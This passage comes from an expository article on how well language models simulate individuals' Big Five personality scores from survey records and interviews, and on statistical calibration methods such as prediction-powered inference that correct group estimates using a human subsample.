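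Given only the tasks, the models could hardly predict which people would score higher than others. The profile correlation was still around 0.5 because it mostly reflects how people in general answer the BFI.

Correlations for whole traits were considerably higher than for single items, as one would expect when errors on individual items partly cancel. These are the across-person correlations for Gemma, the best of the four models overall:

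| Information about the person | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Demographics, tasks, scales below 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Demographics, tasks, scales below 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Demographics, tasks, scales above 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
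| Everything except the Big Five answers | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With the full record, the average over the five traits is 0.69. Park and colleagues, using interviews, obtained only 0.48 with GPT-4o in their original study and 0.56 with Claude Opus 5.5 in the revision. The 0.69 is the best result described so far for individuals' Big Five scores, excluding simulations that received the scores themselves.

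Some of this accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the Twin-2K-500 records include a separate conscientiousness questionnaire and an anxiety scale. Predicting conscientiousness from another conscientiousness questionnaire is close to converting a score between formats. When the personas contained only scales correlating below 0.5, the figure for conscientiousness fell from 0.79 to 0.52. Extraversion was the hardest trait to predict, and the records seem to have no equally close substitute for it.

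Twin-2K-500 is also a public dataset from 2025, so newer models may have seen it in training. They are unlikely to have memorised individual participants, because a model that recognised people from their demographics would have done much better than 0.13 on the items.

Zhang and Ma repeated the test with a different Big Five questionnaire, the 60-item NEO-FFI, and 702 participants in an American panel study of the COVID-19 pandemic. The full record again gave the best results, and personas that contained only the person's written memories of the pandemic gave the worst. Personal text that has little to do with the trait is therefore no better than a list of answers. Adding the survey date or a summary of events at the time made no clear difference.

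### The same five groups with different links

Zhang and Ma also compared the structure of the human and simulated answers, using networks instead of factor analysis. Each item is a point, and two items are linked if their answers are still related after controlling for the other items. Items with many strong links to one another form a community, which is the network equivalent of a trait.

One test is whether the same items form the same communities in both samples. Gemma passed it with all seven kinds of persona, gpt-oss-120b with four, DeepSeek with three and Qwen with one. In most of the other cases, the structures matched only after the researchers removed some items. Gemma reproduced the five communities even from demographics, when its across-person correlation was only 0.13, which shows that a model can match the structure while predicting individuals poorly.

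A stricter test compares how strongly each item is tied to its community in the simulated and human data. No model passed with any persona. More than half of the 44 items differed significantly, often because the simulated ties were too strong, and the differences were most frequent in neuroticism and openness. The same openness score may therefore reflect a different mix of answers in simulated data than in human data. A researcher who compares simulated scores with human ones, or pools them in one regression, would be treating two somewhat different measures as one.

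In the pandemic panel, fewer than half of the items differed. This may not indicate a closer match, because the sample was about a third of the size, which makes differences harder to detect. The human answers also did not separate cleanly into the Big Five.

### Half an hour of questions about a life

Interviews are another source of relevant information. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025), Wang, Zou and colleagues designed an interview specifically to bring out personality. The same team had tested models on the BFI-2 with short descriptions and adjectives in 2024.

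Their Personality Structured Interview has 32 questions on subjects such as school, family, work, friendships and fears. The researchers asked about childhood heroes, the worst part of a job, or a time when the person did not know if they would make it. They avoided turning questionnaire items into questions, because one like "do you value artistic experiences?" tends to get a yes or a no. The interview took 34 minutes on average, and 357 students and working adults completed it along with the BFI-2.

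Seven models then answered the BFI-2 from the transcripts at temperature 0. Their average across-person correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o-mini did as well as GPT-4o, and the small version of Llama 3 did better than the large one. The next table compares GPT-4o's results with three others.

| Source and judge | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
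|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview, GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Two-hour life interview, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Structured interview, human readers | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Survey records, Gemma 4 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The second row comes from Park and colleagues' original study. Wang and colleagues conclude that their own interview achieves comparable results in about a quarter of the time. They may be right, but the two studies used different participants and different versions of the questionnaire, so we can't tell from them which interview is better.

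For the third row, three doctoral students in psychology read transcripts from a trial of the interview and rated the participants. Their ratings correlated 0.36 on average with the participants' own, the typical figure for observers in earlier research. GPT-4o's average was 0.51. It read transcripts from different participants, so the two averages aren't directly comparable, but the model was probably at least as good as trained readers. Its average was fairly close to the 0.56 that Soto and John found for friends and partners, who have known the person for much longer.

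The easiest trait to predict depends on the source. Of the five traits, extraversion had the highest correlation when predicted from the structured interview and the lowest when predicted from the survey records. People who talk about their friendships and hobbies reveal much about how sociable they are, whereas the records included a whole questionnaire on conscientiousness. Neither the first row nor the last shows how well language models predict extraversion in general.

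No single question was essential, since removing one usually changed the share of variance explained by no more than about one percentage point. The interview could perhaps be shorter, but these tests don't show what would happen if ten questions were removed together.

### Good ranking, wrong level

The openness scores had large errors in level despite a correlation of 0.43. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's openness scores were off by 0.80 points on average, and those of the large Llama 3 model by 1.27. GPT-4o's errors for the other four traits were between 0.53 and 0.63.

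A baseline for these errors is a guess that ignores the interview and gives everyone the sample average. If scores are roughly normal, that guess is off by an average of 0.8 standard deviations. In the trial of the interview, the standard deviations ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 points across traits, so the guess would be off by 0.43 to 0.62 points, and by 0.49 for openness. If the 357 participants varied by a similar amount, GPT-4o's scores were no closer to people's own on any trait than the human average would have been, although they did contain information about who scored higher.

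The interviews didn't make group averages more accurate either. Wang and colleagues took scores simulated from the interviews, from short invented descriptions and from adjectives, and compared each set with the scores of 1,559 other Americans. All three methods were about equally accurate on averages, but the interviews better reproduced which items and traits people vary most on. Simulated traits were also related to helpful and harmful behaviour at work, mostly in the right direction except for openness. These relationships were often too strong, the same amplification that Liu and colleagues found.

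Zhang, Liang and colleagues, in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, used interviews that had not been designed for predicting survey answers. Staff of after-school programmes had talked for 15 to 25 minutes about physical activity, their jobs and stress. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then predicted each person's answers to a 15-item questionnaire on why they exercise. Interview content improved the match with the person's actual answers more than demographics did, and its relevance seemed to matter more than its length. The models did worse on negatively worded items, and their answers varied less than the staff's, though the interviews made Claude's and GPT's answers more diverse.

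The models also failed to reproduce the structure of the questionnaire, but only 19 people had completed both the interview and the questionnaire, so the human structure is itself very uncertain. The study is better evidence that ordinary interviews can be useful than of how well they work for any particular trait.

### Does more detail help?

Researchers disagree about the effect of fuller profiles. Bai and colleagues (2025) say that adding detail steadily improves simulated personality, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose digital twins consist of demographic attributes, found that it shrinks the differences between personas.

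Both can be true, because the distance between two personas does not show whether either has moved closer to the person it stands for. Suppose extra detail lowers the spread ratio from 0.6 to 0.4 but raises the correlation with real people from 0.2 to 0.4. The personas are now a third closer together, but they predict individuals better. By the formula used earlier, 1 + s² − 2rs, the squared error falls from 1.12 to 0.84 times the human variance. Conversely, fine-tuning made the twins in the mega-study differ more from one another but made them worse at predicting people.

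The kind of detail probably accounts for much of the rest. Ten more demographic facts are of little help in predicting extraversion, and a model may respond to a long list of them with a cautious, middling answer. By contrast, adding related psychological scales in Zhang and Ma's study clearly raised the correlation with individuals and brought differences between simulated people closer to the real ones.

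Zhang and Ma measured the latter with the slope of the prediction error (simulated minus human answer) on the human answer. If the simulated answers have nothing to do with the person, the slope is −1, since every extra point in the human answer adds a full point to the shortfall. A slope of 0 means that simulated answers rise by one point, on average, for each point in the human ones. It equals

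slope = (spread ratio × across-person correlation) − 1.

The slopes were negative for every persona but closest to 0 for the full record. Relevant detail therefore did not make the simulated people more alike at the expense of real differences. Similarly, Stojanov found that adding Big Five scores to demographics reduced the compression of scores on other constructs.

### Repairing the averages

If a model ranks people well but gets the levels of their scores wrong, human data might correct the levels. Zhang and Ma tried this with the full-record simulations. They used the human answers of 10%, 25% or 50% of the participants to estimate the model's errors, then corrected the simulated answers of everyone else. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits.

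The simplest correction removes the average error on each item. If simulated people average 4.2 on "does a thorough job" and the real people in the calibration group average 3.9, the correction subtracts 0.3 from every simulated answer to that item. A second version also adjusts for how high each simulated answer is, since a model's highest answers tend to be too high and its lowest too low. The table shows the results when the calibration group was 10% of the participants, about 200 people.

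| Measure and correction | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile correlation, no correction | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.531 |
| Profile correlation, average error removed | 0.589 | 0.636 | 0.537 |
| Profile correlation, simulated answer also used | 0.622 | 0.657 | 0.605 |
| Across-person correlation, all three versions | 0.429 | 0.485 | 0.378 |

(The uncorrected profile correlations are lower than those given earlier for the same simulations, perhaps because the researchers averaged them differently.)

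The corrections largely removed the errors in average trait scores and improved the profile correlations, but the across-person correlations in the last row did not move at all. They couldn't have. For a given item, the corrected answer is

corrected answer = a + b × simulated answer,

with the same a and b for everyone. The first version sets b to 1 and changes only a. The second estimates b too. Neither the shift nor the stretch affects a correlation as long as b is positive. If the model had Ann above Ben on an item before the correction, it still has.

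The best value of b is the regression slope from the previous section, about a third for the mega-study twins, so the second correction moves everyone's score towards the human average for the item. This reduces the error for individuals but narrows the spread of scores further.

Adding demographics to the correction can change how people rank, because people with different demographics then receive different adjustments. Doing so made the across-person correlations slightly worse, especially with the smallest calibration group, which had too few people to estimate so many adjustments reliably.

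Zhang and Ma also tried the opposite approach of forcing each item's simulated answers into the human distribution. If 60% of the simulated people answer 4 but only 35% of humans do, the method moves some of the 4s to other options. It chooses them at random because nothing in the data distinguishes one 4 from another. As with the random draws described earlier, the spread looked more human but the predictions got worse. The across-person correlation fell for every model, and with the strongly related scales, Gemma's fell from 0.48 to 0.43.

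The simpler corrections helped somewhat in studying how scales relate to each other. Trait scores corrected this way reproduced the human correlations with other questionnaires better than uncorrected scores did, most reliably when 25% or 50% of the participants had supplied human answers.

### Estimating a group average with a human subsample

Often a researcher needs only a trustworthy estimate for the group, not corrected answers for each person. Hullman and colleagues describe ways to get one, which they call statistical calibration. The researcher treats the language model as a cheap but flawed instrument and uses a sample of real people to measure its errors.

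One version is called prediction-powered inference. To estimate an average, the researcher

1. gives the questionnaire to n people from the population of interest;
2. simulates those same n people;
3. simulates N other people from the same population, who never fill in the questionnaire;
4. adjusts the human average by some fraction λ of the difference between the two simulated averages.

As a formula,

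corrected average = human average − λ × (simulated average of the n people − simulated average of the N others).

Suppose a company wants to know the average extraversion of its staff. It gives the questionnaire to 100 randomly chosen employees, who average 3.20. The model's simulations of those employees average 3.50, about 0.30 too high. Its simulations of 1,000 other employees average 3.60, which suggests that the 100 happen to be less extraverted than their colleagues by 0.10. With λ set to 1, the corrected average is 3.20 − (3.50 − 3.60) = 3.30. The model's tendency to score people too high cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

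But the simulated scores may be only weak evidence that the 100 people are unusually reserved. λ sets how much weight that evidence gets, and its best value depends on how well the simulations predict individuals. The next table uses a human standard deviation of 0.80 and the mega-study's figures for simulations, a spread ratio of 0.63 and an across-person correlation of about 0.2. The margins are for 95% confidence.

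| Estimate | Average extraversion | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 employees only | 3.20 | ±0.157 |
| 1,000 simulations, uncorrected | 3.60 | ±0.031 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 3.30 | ±0.171 |
| Corrected, best λ (0.29) | 3.23 | ±0.154 |

The uncorrected simulations give the narrowest margin of error but the worst estimate. Their margin covers only chance variation between simulated people, so simulating more of them would only narrow it further around the wrong value. Full correction removes the bias but is less precise than ignoring the model. With the best λ, the company gains a little precision, about as much as it would by questioning four more employees.

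### What makes the correction valid

The correction can work even if the model is inaccurate or biased, but the people who answered and those who were only simulated must come from the same population, or the researcher must be able to reweight one group to match the other. If the 100 employees were volunteers, and volunteers are more sociable, the corrected estimate would overstate the whole company's sociability. The model must also not have been trained on the answers used for the correction. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average, with reasonably large samples. Hullman and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee an unbiased result from one particular sample, and that researchers often overlook this.

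The researcher also has to apply the correction to the quantity being studied. Suppose a model scores women 0.1 points too high on extraversion and men 0.1 points too low. With equal numbers of each, its overall average is right, but its gap between women and men is wrong by 0.2 points. To study the gap, the researcher needs to calculate it separately for the people who answered, their simulations and the other simulations, then combine the three gaps as before.

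High accuracy does not prevent this problem. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which a model assigned the correct one of two labels 90% of the time. Its errors were related to the variables under study, so using its labels in a regression as if they were human ones still produced a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

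This is why Hullman and colleagues object to the more common practice of showing that a model matches people on one questionnaire and then trusting it on another. A good match on the first does not establish how the model's errors on the second relate to age, gender or any other variable the researcher wants to compare.

### Why the gains are small, and when they might not be

With the best λ, the number of people who would give an equally precise estimate without any simulations follows from the variance of the corrected average:

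effective sample size = n / (1 − r² × N / (n + N)),

where r is the across-person correlation. The table applies this to 100 people who answered.

| Across-person correlation | With 1,000 other simulations | With unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 113 | 114 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.70 | 180 | 196 |

More simulations hardly help once there are ten times as many as people. Only a better match with individuals does.

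Gains in real applications have been close to those at the top of this table. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which made the human sample as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another application, to two large social surveys with 100 human responses, had a gain of up to 14%. Both gains are about what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.35, although the formula is only a rough guide for the more complicated estimates in the first study.

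Judging by Zhang and Ma's correlations of around 0.7 for trait scores, the gains for Big Five averages could be much larger, with answers from 100 people as informative as answers from nearly 180. But each of the other 1,000 people would need a record containing many related questionnaires. If the company had to collect those first, it would be easier to ask everyone the 44 questions. A 34-minute interview would also take far longer than the questionnaire it is meant to replace. Rich personas make sense for this purpose when the information already exists, as in a long-running panel whose members never answered a personality questionnaire.

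Hullman and colleagues also point out that measuring a model's errors reliably requires a fair number of human answers, and by then the researcher may have enough of them to do without the model.

### A valid average from wrong individuals

The correction uses only the model's average error across people, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose one of the 100 employees has a real extraversion score of 2.9 and a simulated score of 3.9, while another has a real score of 3.5 and a simulated score of 3.1. Subtracting the average error of 0.30 changes the simulated scores to 3.6 and 2.8. Their average is now 3.2, which matches the real average, but each score is off by 0.7 and the less extraverted employee still appears more extraverted.

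Even a useless model can't ruin the group estimate. If the simulated scores were random numbers, the best λ would be 0, and the estimate would simply be the average score of the 100 people the company had asked. That estimate would be valid for the group, but it would tell the company nothing about the extraversion of any individual it hadn't asked.
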